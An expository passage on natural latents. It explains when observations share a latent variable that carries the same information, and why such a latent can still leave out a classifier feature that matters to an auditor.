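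Many correlated things have no natural latent. The heights of two siblings are correlated, for example, but no informative quantity can be worked out exactly from either height alone. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts. Two touching regions of the gas would share more than their temperature, so dividing the gas differently could remove the natural latent. The investigator therefore still has a choice to make, but chooses the observations to be explained rather than the latent variables. Once the observations are chosen, any two natural latents for them must contain the same information.

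These conditions are hard for a neural network to meet. Suppose the first and second halves of every customer review each reveal its sentiment and topic, and have nothing else in common. Sentiment and topic together are then a natural latent, and any model that accounts for how the halves are related must contain both. But nothing guarantees that such a model contains the review classifier's third coordinate, because we have no reason to think either half of a review reveals it. That coordinate decides the output whenever it is active, so a perfect translation of what the observers share could leave out what an auditor most needs to understand.

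Two latents can also contain the same information without using the same concepts. If each half of a very long series of mental tests revealed both verbal and mathematical ability, the two abilities together would approximately be a natural latent, but so would the rotated pair, which is general ability and how much better someone is with words than with mathematics.
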